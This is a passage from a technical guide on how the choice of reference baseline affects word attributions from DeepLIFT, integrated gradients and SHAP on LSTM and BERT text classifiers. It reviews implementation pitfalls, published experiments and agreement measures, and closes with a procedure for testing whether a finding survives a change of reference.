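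The same confusion affects defaults. If the user specifies no reference, Captum uses 0 for every input, which means the zero vector if the inputs are embeddings and whichever token has number 0 if they are token numbers. A reply on GitHub about integrated gradients describes the default as "effectively PAD for BERT", but in another vocabulary token 0 could be the unknown-word token or an ordinary word. Two programs that both report "baseline = 0" may therefore have used different references. Writing out the reference as an explicit array avoids this.

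The order of the array's dimensions also matters, because Captum joins the text and the reference along the first dimension, which should index the texts. In PyTorch's LSTM, the first dimension indexes the words by default. A classifier that keeps this default would process the reference as a continuation of the text, so a six-word review would become a twelve-word one.

Many classifiers also take the length of each text as an input so that they can skip the padding. Captum uses the same lengths when it runs the classifier on the reference. This works for a reference of zeros, which should have as many steps as the text. When the references are real texts, a 20-word reference for a six-word review loses its last 14 words, and a reference shorter than the review has padding processed as if it were text. Some classifiers instead calculate the length by counting the tokens that are not padding.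 A reference made only of padding then has length zero, and the program either fails or returns the output for an empty text.

If the network skips padded positions, their scores are zero. If it processes them, a trained padding vector differs from the zero reference, so the padding gets nonzero scores. A display that hides the padding will then show word scores that do not add up to the total.

Arras, Osman and colleagues left start and end markers out of their arithmetic task because it was unclear what score a marker should get. A marker that is the same in the input and the reference gets a score of zero. An LSTM's gates at that step can still differ between the two passes because its hidden state differs, and that part of the change is attributed to the earlier words. A comparison of references needs to treat the markers the same way in each one, or it would mix the effect of changing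 the reference with the effect of replacing the markers.

### A blank text with a confident prediction

As the previous section showed, an LSTM's memory can build up over a row of zeros or padding. The LSTM equations imply that this buildup can produce a confident prediction.

If, for illustration, each blank step adds 0.1 to the memory and the forget gate stays at 0.98, the memory is 0.9 after 10 steps and 4.0 after 80, approaching 5. With an output gate of 0.9 and a final weight of 4, the logit for "negative" is 2.6 after 10 steps and 3.6 after 80. The model therefore gives a blank 80-step text a 97% probability of being negative. If a scathing 80-word review also has a logit of 3.6, its word scores relative to this blank baseline add up to zero.

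Forget gates close to 1 let an LSTM learn from the first word as well as from the last, as Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues explain. But they also make the network accumulate small effects over a long row of blanks.

The build-up also increases the credit lost by treating gates as fixed weights. If the reference memory is 4.0 and a word in the text lowers the forget gate from 0.98 to 0.5, the lost credit is $-0.48 \times 4.0 = -1.92$. The earlier check of the reference output at several lengths shows whether this loss is likely to matter.

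Logits are again the better scale, and Poerner and colleagues also used them for DeepLIFT. Captum computes attributions for whatever the model returns, so if the last layer is a softmax or sigmoid, the user has to remove it first.

### A case: SHAP's Keras notebook

SHAP's *Keras LSTM for IMDB Sentiment Classification* is a short official example of DeepSHAP on an LSTM. It trains a classifier on 25,000 film reviews, cut or padded to 80 tokens, and explains its predictions for ten test reviews, using the first 100 training reviews as the reference set. The code shows several of these traps.

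The explainer receives token IDs, and the code does not show how SHAP handles the step from IDs to embeddings. The scores may still be valid, which a user can check by adding up the 80 scores for a review and comparing the sum with the model's output on that review minus its average output on the 100 references.

The network has no mask, so it processes padding as ordinary input. Keras puts the padding at the front by default. When the notebook compares a short review with a long one, padding positions in the short review line up with real words in the long one and can get attribution scores.

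The output is a probability, and the classifier is overconfident. After 15 rounds of training, its accuracy was 99.7% on the training reviews and 80.9% on the test reviews, while its test loss had risen from 0.40 to 1.09. The 100 references are training reviews, so the model's output must be close to 0 or 1 for nearly all of them. The average of these outputs is roughly the share of positive reviews among the references. An average near 0.5 would therefore look neutral even though the model gives almost none of the references a neutral score.

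The notebook also mislabels the words. Keras shifts the word numbers in this data set by three to make room for special tokens, and the notebook does not undo the shift when it turns numbers back into words. The score for *the* therefore appears under *of*. Even perfect scores would be misleading with these labels, and the convergence delta would not reveal the error.

The notebook cautions against SHAP's summary plot, which would combine scores by position and so mix the first words of all the reviews. It suggests grouping the scores by word to summarize the whole data set.

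### TimeSHAP needs only the outputs

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) also avoids the gate problem, because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It adapts KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by running the model on partly replaced inputs and fitting a weighted linear model to the outputs. The linear model has one coefficient per player, and these coefficients are the scores. The method works with a built-in LSTM or GRU, and even with a classifier that is only available over the internet.

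TimeSHAP can score steps (words, in the case of text), input features across all steps, or single features at single steps. TimeSHAP's reference repeats the average training input at every step. When the inputs are embeddings, this is a form of the mean-embedding reference.

TimeSHAP groups old steps together to limit the number of partly replaced inputs. It splits the sequence into an older and a newer part and computes exact Shapley values for the two, which takes four model runs. It starts with the split at the end of the sequence and moves it back until the older part's Shapley value is smaller in magnitude than a chosen threshold. It then treats the older part as a single player.

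Bento and colleagues tested this on a GRU that detects takeovers of bank accounts. For sequences that the model flagged as fraud, they could keep about 10% of the original length because old events had little influence. Text is different because the opening sentence of a review may contain the verdict. A group can also have a score near zero because *great* and *dreadful* cancel inside it. Switching the grouping off is safer for short texts. For long texts, sentences work better as Shapley players than a single group of, say, all the words before word 60.

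Output-only methods also depend on how the network handles partly replaced inputs. In the subtraction task of Arras, Osman and colleagues, replacing one input at a time with zeros put only 25% of the total score on the two numbers that mattered, compared with 99% for LRP with fixed-weight gates. They suspect that the networks behaved erratically with one number missing because every training example had two. TimeSHAP replaces many combinations of inputs, but the resulting inputs can be just as unlike the training data.

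For classifiers that give an output after every word, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) describes an extension, IT-SHAP, that explains each output using only the steps up to that point.

### An order of work

1. Choose the class to explain and make the model return its logit, without a final softmax or sigmoid.
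2. Run the installed library on $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 1)$ with a zero reference, and see how it treats products.
3. Replace a built-in LSTM or GRU with a custom cell, copy the weights, and confirm that the logits match.
4. Use embeddings as the input, with texts in the first dimension, and write out the reference as an array of the same shape.
5. Decide which positions to replace, and treat markers, padding and lengths the same way for every reference.
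6. Run the classifier on each reference alone, at the lengths of the texts to be explained, and record the logits.
7. Compute the scores and check the convergence delta for every pair of text and reference, before averaging or rescaling anything. Look for a fault if it exceeds about 0.001.
8. For a few texts of six to ten words, compute exact Shapley values with the same reference and the same logit. Small differences are normal because DeepLIFT is an approximation, but opposite signs on important words need an explanation.
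9. Change the reference and nothing else, then repeat steps 6 and 7.

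## How much the choice has changed results in experiments

Changing the reference can change word attributions even when the software computes them correctly. Measuring how much this matters is hard because nobody usually knows which words a classifier relied on. One solution is to train a classifier that has to rely on particular words, then check whether those words receive high attributions.

### Planting words that decide the label

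*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* carried out this test on three data sets. SST2 consists of one-sentence film reviews with an average of 20 tokens, and IMDB of film reviews about ten times as long. The third, Toxicity, contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. The researchers added invented tokens to each data set, such as #0 and #1, and made the label depend on them through one of three rules:

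- **Single word:** #0 anywhere in the text means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- **Word in context:** #0 or #1 decides the label only if another invented token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 are in the text, and whichever comes first decides the label.

To make each example, they picked a text at random, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the rule. A positive review could therefore be labeled "negative". These examples made each data set 20% larger. For the two rules with a pair of tokens, they also inserted one token alone into some of the original texts without changing the label, so that the classifier could not rely on just one of the two tokens.

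The researchers then checked that their LSTMs had learned the rule. On a test set in which every text contained the planted words, these LSTMs were at least 99.8% accurate. LSTMs trained only on the original data got 50%, which is chance level, so nothing else in those texts indicated the label. On the original test sets, learning the rule lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 percentage points for SST2 and not at all for the other two datasets.

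These checks show that the classifier needs the planted words, so a good attribution should rank them at the top. Because the checks don't show how to divide credit within a pair, the test measures only the ranking, using precision and mean rank. Precision is the share of the top-scoring words that were planted, counting the top one for the single-word rule and the top two for the others. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted words. A random ranking has a precision of 0.10 or less on every task.

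### Three references on an LSTM

The LSTM was bidirectional, with an attention layer that weighted its hidden states before classification. Attributions were computed by applying integrated gradients to the logit. The table gives the precision for each reference, with the mean rank in brackets.

| Data set and rule | Zero vector | Unknown-word token | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single word | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) |
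| SST2, word in context | 0.72 (11) | 0.87 (6) | 0.77 (10) |
| SST2, ordered pair | 0.83 (6) | 0.71 (12) | 0.85 (6) |
| IMDB, single word | 0.99 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 0.99 (1) |
| IMDB, word in context | 0.67 (118) | 0.71 (112) | 0.67 (126) |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.80 (97) | 0.79 (94) | 0.79 (100) |
| Toxicity, single word | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) |
| Toxicity, word in context | 0.95 (3) | 0.71 (29) | 0.68 (26) |
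| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.95 (3) | 0.78 (20) | 0.67 (20) |

All three references identified single planted words almost every time. A developer looking for one word that decides the label by itself, as *charles* may have done in the question classifier from the first section, could probably have used any of them.

The references differed more when the label depended on two words. On the ordered pairs in Toxicity, precision was 0.95 with zeros and 0.67 with padding. A precision of 0.5 means finding one of the two words, so padding probably found only one in about two thirds of the comments. The gap looks even larger in the mean ranks, since a reader would have to go through 3 words on average to find both with zeros, but 20 with padding.

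No reference was best on every task. The unknown-word token did best on SST2's word in context and worst on its ordered pairs. Over the six two-word tasks, zeros had the highest average precision, at 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the unknown-word token and 0.74 for padding. This lead comes entirely from Toxicity, since on the four film-review tasks zeros averaged 0.76 and the other two references each averaged 0.77.

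It is unclear why zeros did so well on Toxicity. The unknown-word token may stand for misspelled insults there, which would make it a poor neutral word, but that would not explain why padding did just as badly. Part of the gap between zeros and the other references may also come from the treatment of special tokens, such as start and end markers. The paper's appendix describes leaving these tokens unchanged for references other than zero, which suggests that the zero reference replaced them as well.

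The unknown-word token also had an advantage as a reference because the researchers randomly replaced a tenth of the words with it during training, so the LSTM had learned to treat it as a missing word. Many classifiers are trained without this step, and the same reference might give worse results for them.

Each of these results comes from a single training run. LSTMs trained on the same data from different random starting points can differ, and the researchers didn't measure by how much. A gap of 0.04, as on IMDB's word in context, could easily be chance. The gaps of more than 0.2 on Toxicity are less likely to be chance, especially since they appear under two rules and the researchers trained a separate classifier for each.

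### Where the missing word went

On IMDB, the mean ranks were around 100 even though precisions were 0.67 to 0.80. This could happen if one planted word usually ranked near the top and the other often ranked far down.

Take the word in context with the zero reference. If one of the two words was always in the top two, a precision of 0.67 means that both were there in 34% of the reviews. In the other 66%, the missing word must have had an average rank $r$ that satisfies

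$$0.34 \times 2 + 0.66 \times r = 118$$

This gives $r \approx 178$. The reviews had about 240 tokens, judging by the mean rank of 120 for a single word in a random ranking, so the missing word was on average about three quarters of the way down. The ranking runs from the most positive score to the most negative, so the word probably often had a negative score.

A display that colours words by absolute score might still have made that word stand out, as evidence against the class. The three references hardly differ here, with mean ranks of 112 to 126, so changing the reference would not have solved the problem. A reader who tried all three could have taken their agreement as a sign that the explanation was complete.

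### The method mattered as much as the reference

The same experiment included gradient times input, which has a built-in zero reference. Comparing it with integrated gradients from a zero reference shows the effect of changing only the method.

| Data set and rule (LSTM) | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients, zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| SST2, word in context | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 0.92 | 0.83 |
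| IMDB, word in context | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Toxicity, word in context | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The largest difference is 0.32, slightly more than the largest difference between references in the previous table (0.28). This matters in practice because DeepLIFT with a reference of zeros gives nearly the same results as gradient times input if the program cannot access the LSTM's gates. On IMDB's word in context, such a fault could reduce precision more than any change of reference would.

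The experiment also tested LIME, which repeatedly removes random words from a text and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. LIME doesn't use a reference as DeepLIFT does, but like a Shapley method, it requires a choice of how to remove words. On the LSTM, with 3,000 altered texts per explanation, replacing words with the unknown-word token gave a precision of 0.84 on SST2's word in context, while deleting them gave 0.72. On Toxicity's word in context, deletion was better, with a precision of 0.96 compared with 0.85 for replacement.

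Integrated gradients showed the same pattern on these two tasks, with the unknown-word token doing better than zeros on SST2 and worse on Toxicity. This hints that which replacement works depends on the classifier as well as the method. But the pattern did not hold on SST2's ordered pairs, where the unknown-word token beat deletion with LIME but lost to zeros with integrated gradients.

### Probabilities made one result worse

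Using the probability instead of the logit lowered the precision of integrated gradients for some references. For single words in IMDB, precision fell from 0.99 to 0.78 with zeros and to 0.83 with padding, but stayed at 1.00 with the unknown-word token. The reference therefore mattered even for the simplest rule when probabilities were explained.

Gradient times input did not have this problem, and the reason also applies to DeepLIFT. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit times the slope of the sigmoid:

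$$\frac{\partial \sigma(f)}{\partial x_t} = \sigma'(f)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}$$

At any one point, $\sigma'(f)$ is the same positive number for all words, so it doesn't change their ranking. Integrated gradients averages over many points along a path, and $\sigma'(f)$ is large only where the classifier is undecided, with a logit near zero. The average therefore depends mostly on that region, and paths from different references cross it in different places.

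With a single reference, DeepLIFT applies the same positive multiplier, $\Delta\sigma/\Delta f$, to every word at the final sigmoid, so switching from logits to probabilities changes the size of the scores but not their order. With a reference set, each reference has its own multiplier, so the order of the averaged scores can change. The drop on IMDB therefore applies to integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT with a single reference would not show it.

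### BERT reacted more strongly

The same tests on BERT gave much larger differences between references. On single words in IMDB, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.99 with mask tokens, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding. On ordered pairs in SST2, precision was 0.71, 0.31 and 0.14, respectively. Mask tokens did at least as well as zeros on all nine tasks, but padding did slightly better than mask tokens on single words in SST2, at 0.79 against 0.71.

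For BERT, but not for the LSTM, the choice of reference could determine whether the attributions revealed even a single planted word. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made almost no difference in most settings.

Oddly, the results with zeros match those of gradient times input to two decimal places on all nine tasks. Layer normalisation may explain this. This operation, near the start of BERT, rescales each token's vector to a standard size. If the reference replaces the vectors just before this operation, shrinking a vector towards zero has practically no effect on the output until it reaches zero, and all the gradients along the path point in the same direction. Because scaling the vector has practically no effect, the score $x_t \cdot \partial f / \partial x_t$ should also be almost exactly zero for every word, and the ranking would depend on very small remaining values.

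If this is what happened, the poor results with zeros were due to that part of BERT and are weak evidence about zero vectors in general. The LSTM had no such operation at its input, and zeros worked reasonably well for it.

Ranking words by the size (L2 norm) of their gradients, which requires no reference, gave the best results for BERT. This method's precision was 0.87 on IMDB's word-in-context task and at least 0.96 on the other eight tasks. But its scores have no sign, and on the LSTM it found only about half of the planted words in the two-word tasks.

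### Four references on RoBERTa

Aghababaei and colleagues compared four baselines (zeros, mask tokens, padding and the vocabulary mean) on BERTAgent, a model based on the BERT variant RoBERTa. They used integrated gradients with 300 steps on 1,600 tweets about COVID-19, 1,500 sentences from film reviews, 1,335 sentences from stories about verbal abuse and 300 very short tweets.

The correct attributions for these texts were unknown, so the experiments measured how much the output changed when words were removed. The comprehensiveness test removed the words with the largest absolute scores. If those words matter, the output should change a lot. The sufficiency test kept only those words, in which case the output should change little. The experiments repeated both tests with different shares of words removed.

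Zeros, padding and the mean embedding performed about equally well on all four data sets. Mask tokens did worst on both measures, by a small but statistically significant margin.

These tests would miss some effects of the reference because they use absolute scores and don't check whether a word's score has the right sign. In the additive classifier from the second section, switching from zeros to the mean embedding turned the score of *film* negative, which readers would notice in a coloured display. A test that removes the top two or three words first could still give the same result with either reference. The tests also measure a word's importance by removing it, which can leave a text unlike those in the training data.

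Mask tokens did best in the planted-word tests on BERT but worst in the experiment by Aghababaei and colleagues. The two experiments used different models, tasks and measures, any of which could explain the difference. Aghababaei and colleagues also kept the special tokens unchanged for every reference, including zeros. This may have avoided whatever made zeros do so badly on BERT, which would have helped zeros rank above mask tokens.

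Mask tokens had the smallest approximation error, a relative version of the convergence delta. Zeros had a slightly larger error, and padding and the mean embedding had the largest. Mask tokens therefore gave the scores that came closest to adding up to the change in output, but the top words they picked mattered least to the output. The error is divided by the difference between the output on the text and the output on the reference, so it can also be large just because those outputs are similar.

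Aghababaei and colleagues also ran DeepLIFT, using the library's standard implementation without varying the reference. It took 0.05 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 for integrated gradients. But DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, a Shapley-style variant of integrated gradients, did worst on both removal tests in all four data sets. Here too, the method seems to have mattered more than the choice between zeros, padding and the mean embedding.

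### DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP on the same LSTM

None of the experiments so far changed DeepLIFT's reference. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) came closest to such a test on a recurrent classifier in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. They measured the agreement between several explanation methods on the same classifiers to find out whether it makes sense to judge one method by its agreement with others.

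They trained a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer on five data sets. SST-2 and IMDb contain film reviews, and the other three contain pairs of texts. In SNLI and MNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in Quora, whether two questions mean the same thing. For each data set, they trained three LSTMs from different random starting points and explained 500 test examples for each. They ranked all the words in each example by score and computed Kendall's tau between the rankings of two methods.

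| Data set (LSTM) | DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP | DeepLIFT and integrated gradients | Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| IMDb | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| MNLI | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Quora | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| SNLI | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

If no scores are tied, two rankings with a Kendall's tau of $\tau$ disagree on the order of a fraction $(1-\tau)/2$ of word pairs. For DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, this is about 6% on SST-2 and 21% on SNLI. In a 20-word text, which has 190 pairs, that would be about 12 pairs at the SST-2 rate and 40 at the SNLI rate.

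Tau also varied widely between examples. The standard deviation for DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP was 0.27 on SNLI and 0.32 on Quora, so a tau of around 0.3 was not unusual, even though the mean was about twice that.

If DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP had used the same single reference, their scores would have been identical and tau would have been 1. Something in their setups must have differed, most likely the references. The paper specifies only that all methods used "the padding token as a baseline where applicable". sfschouten's setup instructions in *Court of XAI*, the study's code repository, do not mention references.

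Neely and colleagues used the Captum library. In Captum's 2026 source code, the DeepSHAP function rejects a single reference with an error message that recommends ordinary DeepLIFT instead. If the 2022 version did the same, they must have given DeepSHAP at least two references. Several copies of the same padding text would have passed this check, but the averaged scores would still have matched DeepLIFT's. The references were therefore probably different texts or vectors, although random behaviour in the classifier, such as dropout left on by mistake, could also have lowered tau.

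The figures of 0.87 and 0.58 show how much DeepLIFT's rankings changed in a real LSTM when part of the set-up, most likely the reference, changed. They don't identify which references produced the change, but rerunning the experiment with known references could.

Neely and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, where tau between DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP ranged from 0.45 to 0.60 and agreement was low even on the film reviews. This fits with the planted-word experiment, where changing the reference also had a larger effect on BERT than on the LSTM.

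### What a low tau can hide

Kendall's tau weights every pair of words equally, even pairs whose scores are both near zero. Neely and colleagues show an SST-2 sentence for which nearly all methods highlighted *technically* and the coloured texts looked much alike, yet the average tau between the methods was 0.01. Most of the disagreement in such a case is about words that readers would ignore. A tau of 0.58 could mean that DeepSHAP found different important words in the SNLI examples, or that it ranked the unimportant ones in a different order.

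Random sampling can also lower tau. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, used 250 samples per text for LIME, while the 2022 version used 1,000. On IMDb, tau between LIME and integrated gradients on the LSTM rose from 0.25 to 0.65. Tau between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients was 0.73 in both versions, so the change must have come from LIME. More samples are probably only part of the reason, because tau for LIME on SST-2 fell from 0.62 to 0.50.

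DeepSHAP has a similar weakness when its reference set is small. If the references are five randomly chosen reviews, drawing another five at random could give a noticeably different word ranking. It helps to compare two draws of the same kind of reference before attributing a disagreement to the kind of reference used.

The 2021 version did not report the agreement between DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, because similar algorithms would naturally agree. That was reasonable for its purpose, but the similarity is useful for studying references because it leaves fewer other reasons for the two methods' results to differ.

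### Tables of numbers

The effect of a reference is easier to interpret in tabular data, where each input is a quantity such as age or income. The clearest case so far is the mortality prediction of Chen and colleagues, described in the second section. Comparing the man with other older men instead of the general population changed which of his traits mattered.

That example compares two populations, so its result does not directly apply to the choice between zeros and the mean. In tabular data, zeros and the mean are often the same reference, because many people standardise each column before training by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A study that compared the two on standardised data would therefore find no difference.

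Without standardisation, zero can be an impossible value. No living patient has a blood pressure of zero, so every real patient differs from a zero reference by a large amount. Word embeddings lie between these two cases, since their mean may or may not be close to zero. Tabular results therefore support the claim that a score depends on the reference, but they are little help in predicting how much attributions will differ between a zero reference and the mean embedding in an LSTM.

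### From integrated gradients to DeepLIFT on an LSTM

None of these studies tested the choice directly by running DeepLIFT on an LSTM or GRU text classifier with several known references, including the mean embedding. The planted-word experiment used this kind of classifier, but with integrated gradients and without the mean embedding. Aghababaei and colleagues included the mean embedding, but on a transformer. Neely and colleagues ran DeepLIFT on an LSTM, but did not report which references DeepSHAP used.

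How well the planted-word results carry over to DeepLIFT depends on how closely its scores match those of integrated gradients. On the LSTM of Neely and colleagues, tau between the two methods was 0.87 for SST-2 and 0.73 for IMDb, so DeepLIFT would probably also find single planted words in short film reviews with any of the three references. For pairs of sentences, tau was only 0.25 to 0.50, so results for one method are a poor guide to the other. On DistilBERT, tau was at most 0.22.

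Even the high figure for SST-2 may be inaccurate. If the LSTM used PyTorch's built-in layer, Captum did not compute true DeepLIFT scores for it, and a correct calculation with a custom cell might show higher or lower agreement with integrated gradients.

The planted words may also make the task too easy. They were new to the vocabulary, and the classifier learned their embeddings from examples in which they always determined the label. These embeddings probably lie far from zero, padding and the unknown-word token, so the difference that DeepLIFT multiplies would be large with any of these references. An ordinary word like *tedious* might be closer to one of them, which would make its score depend more on the choice of reference. The near-perfect results for single words are best seen as an upper limit for DeepLIFT on natural text.

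The two-word results are a better guide to what can go wrong, because an LSTM has to combine the two words through its gates, where DeepLIFT's treatment of products also affects the scores. Changing the reference changed the precision of integrated gradients by up to 0.28 on these tasks. There is no reason to expect DeepLIFT to be less sensitive, since its multipliers depend on the reference at every gate, but a different reference could work best for it.

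The mean embedding has the least evidence behind it. Its good results on RoBERTa came from removal tests that ignore the sign of an attribution, which is the property the mean embedding is most likely to change. RoBERTa also has layer normalisation, which an ordinary LSTM lacks. The reason to use the mean embedding for an LSTM is still that it makes a typical word score about zero in an additive classifier. None of these experiments tested whether that also holds in an LSTM, which has gates.

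## Testing whether a finding survives a change of reference

None of the experiments so far ran DeepLIFT on an LSTM with several known references, so anyone who wants to rely on a word attribution has to test it on their own classifier. They can do this by changing only the reference and checking whether a finding based on the scores, such as "the model relies on *not*", still holds.

1. State the finding in a form that could turn out to be false.
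2. Run the classifier on each reference alone, at the lengths of the texts concerned, and record the outputs.
3. Confirm summation-to-delta for every pair of text and reference.
4. Score the same texts against a zero or padding reference, the mean embedding and a reference set.
5. Compare the scores using several measures of agreement.
6. Check whether the finding itself holds under each reference.
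7. Compare the changes with the variation between retrained models and between random draws of the reference set.

### A finding that can fail

"The model relies on *not*" is too vague to test. It could mean that *not* has a negative score for the class "positive", that it has one of the two largest scores in absolute value, or that it scores lower than *good*. Any of these can be true while another is false. The comparison with *good* is the safest, because it still holds if a new reference shifts every word's score equally.

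It is best to choose the wording of the finding, the class, the texts and the number of top words before computing scores for a second reference. Otherwise the analyst may be tempted to keep whichever version passed.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists when they would say that two explanations of the same prediction disagree. Twenty-one counted different top features as a disagreement, 19 counted a different sign, and 18 counted a different order among the top features. Most findings that people act on therefore concern a few prominent words, so the test should concentrate on those.

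### Checks before comparing

The reference output determines how much of a prediction the word attributions explain. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) gives an example in which a transformer rates "The beautiful images and solemn words" as 99.1% likely to be positive. When unknown-word tokens replace everything except *words*, the probability is still 94.8%. In logits, that is a fall from about 4.7 to 2.9. If a reference had the same output as this nearly blank text, the word attributions would add up to only 1.8 and leave out most of the positive prediction.

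If the scores don't add up to the difference between the two outputs, the fault in the code has to be fixed before the comparison. Sarpong and Commey suggest similar checks when methods disagree: that the methods explain the same output, that they use the same units (words or tokens), and that each method's approximation error has been estimated. They treat a disagreement as real only when these conditions are met.

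The references also have to differ from one another. A padding vector of zeros is identical to the zero reference, and a mean embedding with a very small norm is close to it, so testing either one adds little.

Using far-fetched references doesn't make the test stricter. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) varied the reference for DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and two other methods on five tabular datasets. They then replaced the top-scoring inputs with noise and measured how much the model's performance fell. References drawn uniformly from each input's valid range, or set to the most distant example in the data, often did little better than a random reference. If a finding fails only against a reference like these, the problem is more likely to be the reference than the finding.

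### Four measures of agreement

**Kendall's tau** compares two rankings of the same words. For each pair of words, one checks whether both references put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs have the same order and $D$ have opposite orders, then for $n$ words without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Besides giving negligible words full weight, tau ignores the size of the scores. Subtracting the same amount from every word's score leaves tau at 1 even if half the signs change.

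**Overlap of the top $k$ words** is the number of words that appear in both top-$k$ sets, ranked by absolute attribution, divided by $k$. Krishna and colleagues call it feature agreement. Some papers instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both sets and so gives lower values when the sets partly overlap. Overlap doesn't account for the signs of the attributions or the order of words within the set, and a word can drop out of the set because its attribution is only slightly smaller than another word's.

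The choice of $k$ matters too, because two random sets of $k$ words from an $n$-word text share a fraction $k/n$ of their words on average. For an LSTM that sorts news sentences by topic, Krishna and colleagues used $k = 11$, a quarter of the average length. Random overlap is then 0.25 for a sentence of average length, but it is 0.5 for the top two words of a four-word text.

**The share of words whose score changes sign** is the number of words that score positive under one reference and negative under the other, divided by $n$. It counts a change from 0.01 to −0.01 the same as one from 0.9 to −0.9, so it helps to set a minimum size below which a score counts as neither positive nor negative.

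**The change in total attribution** is the sum of the scores under reference $B$ minus the sum under reference $A$. If both sums are correct, the output on the text cancels:

$$\sum_t \phi_t^{B} - \sum_t \phi_t^{A} = f(r_A) - f(r_B)$$

The change in total attribution doesn't capture redistribution, because credit can move from one word to another while the total stays the same. Dividing this change by the number of words, $n$, gives the average shift per word. Subtracting that average from each word's own change leaves the redistribution.

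Almost all the data scientists interviewed said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. But scores from one method for one logit have the same unit under different references, so subtracting them makes sense.

### "Not a good film"

The following scores are invented. They explain the logit for "positive", which is −0.8 for this text, so the classifier considers it negative.

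| Word | Zero | Mean embedding | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *not* | −0.9 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| *a* | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| *good* | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| *film* | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| Reference output | −0.9 | 0.1 | −1.4 |

Compared with the zero reference, the other two give these results:

| Measure | Mean embedding | Padding |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau, signed scores | 1.00 | 0.67 |
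| Kendall's tau, absolute scores | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Overlap of the top two words | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Signs changed | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Change in total | −1.0 | +0.5 |

With the mean embedding, the signed order is the same as with zeros, from *good* down to *not*, so tau is 1, but *a* and *film* turn negative. With padding, *a* and *film* swap places. Five pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. Only *film* changes sign, but *not* drops out of the top two by absolute score, because its 0.3 is now below the 0.4 for *a*.

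The padding and zero baselines' rankings of words by signed score agree fairly well, but their rankings by absolute score have a tau of zero. Anyone who reports a tau should therefore say whether they ranked signed or absolute scores.

Switching to the mean embedding spreads the change in total almost evenly across the words. Scores fall by 0.25 per word on average, and each word's change is within 0.05 of that. Switching to padding raises scores by 0.125 per word on average, but the score for *not* rises by 0.6 while the score for *film* falls by 0.3. Padding therefore moves credit between words, which is more serious for a finding about one of them.

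| Finding | Zero | Mean embedding | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Not* counts against "positive" | holds | holds | holds |
| *Not* scores lower than *good* | holds | holds | holds |
| *Not* is among the top two words | holds | holds | fails |
| *Film* counts towards "positive" | holds | fails | fails |

The finding about *film* fails under the mean embedding even though tau is 1, while the first two findings survive under padding even though tau on absolute scores is 0. A finding can therefore fail when average agreement is high, or survive when it is low.

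The classifier's output for each reference limits what the scores can explain about the negative prediction. The logit is −0.9 for a row of zeros and −1.4 for padding, both lower than for the text, so under these references the words together raise the logit. Only the scores for the mean embedding add up to a negative total, so only they explain why the text's logit is lower than its reference's.

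### What to measure the changes against

A tau of 0.67 is hard to interpret without knowing how much tau varies for other reasons. One yardstick is the variation between models that differ only in their random initial weights.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of transformer classifiers that differed only in the starting values of their final layers. They compared the top 25% of words by attribution on texts for which both models made the same prediction. For integrated gradients, the Jaccard index ranged from 35% to 82% across models and data sets and averaged 56%, which corresponds to sharing about 72% of the top words. An LSTM trained from scratch starts with all its weights random, so its attributions could vary more.

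In the same study, Zafar and colleagues also compared a trained model with a copy whose final layers had random weights. The average overlap was still 50% for integrated gradients, but for KernelSHAP it fell from 65% to 29%. Much of the overlap for integrated gradients therefore came from something other than what the final layers had learned. If the attributions from two references share half of their top words, it is worth checking whether those from an untrained copy of the LSTM would overlap just as much.

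Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) used a more thorough method in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. They trained 200 transformers per task with different random seeds, kept those with equivalent accuracy, and used only texts on which all the remaining models agreed. For each text, they correlated each model's word scores with the average scores of the other models.

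In one task, ten-word sentences contained *John* in one class and *James* in the other, and the correlations were close to perfect. When random words replaced *James*, so that only the absence of *John* marked the second class, the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. Stability also differed between classes in a task that classified press articles as information or opinion. It therefore makes sense to compute a separate yardstick for each class.

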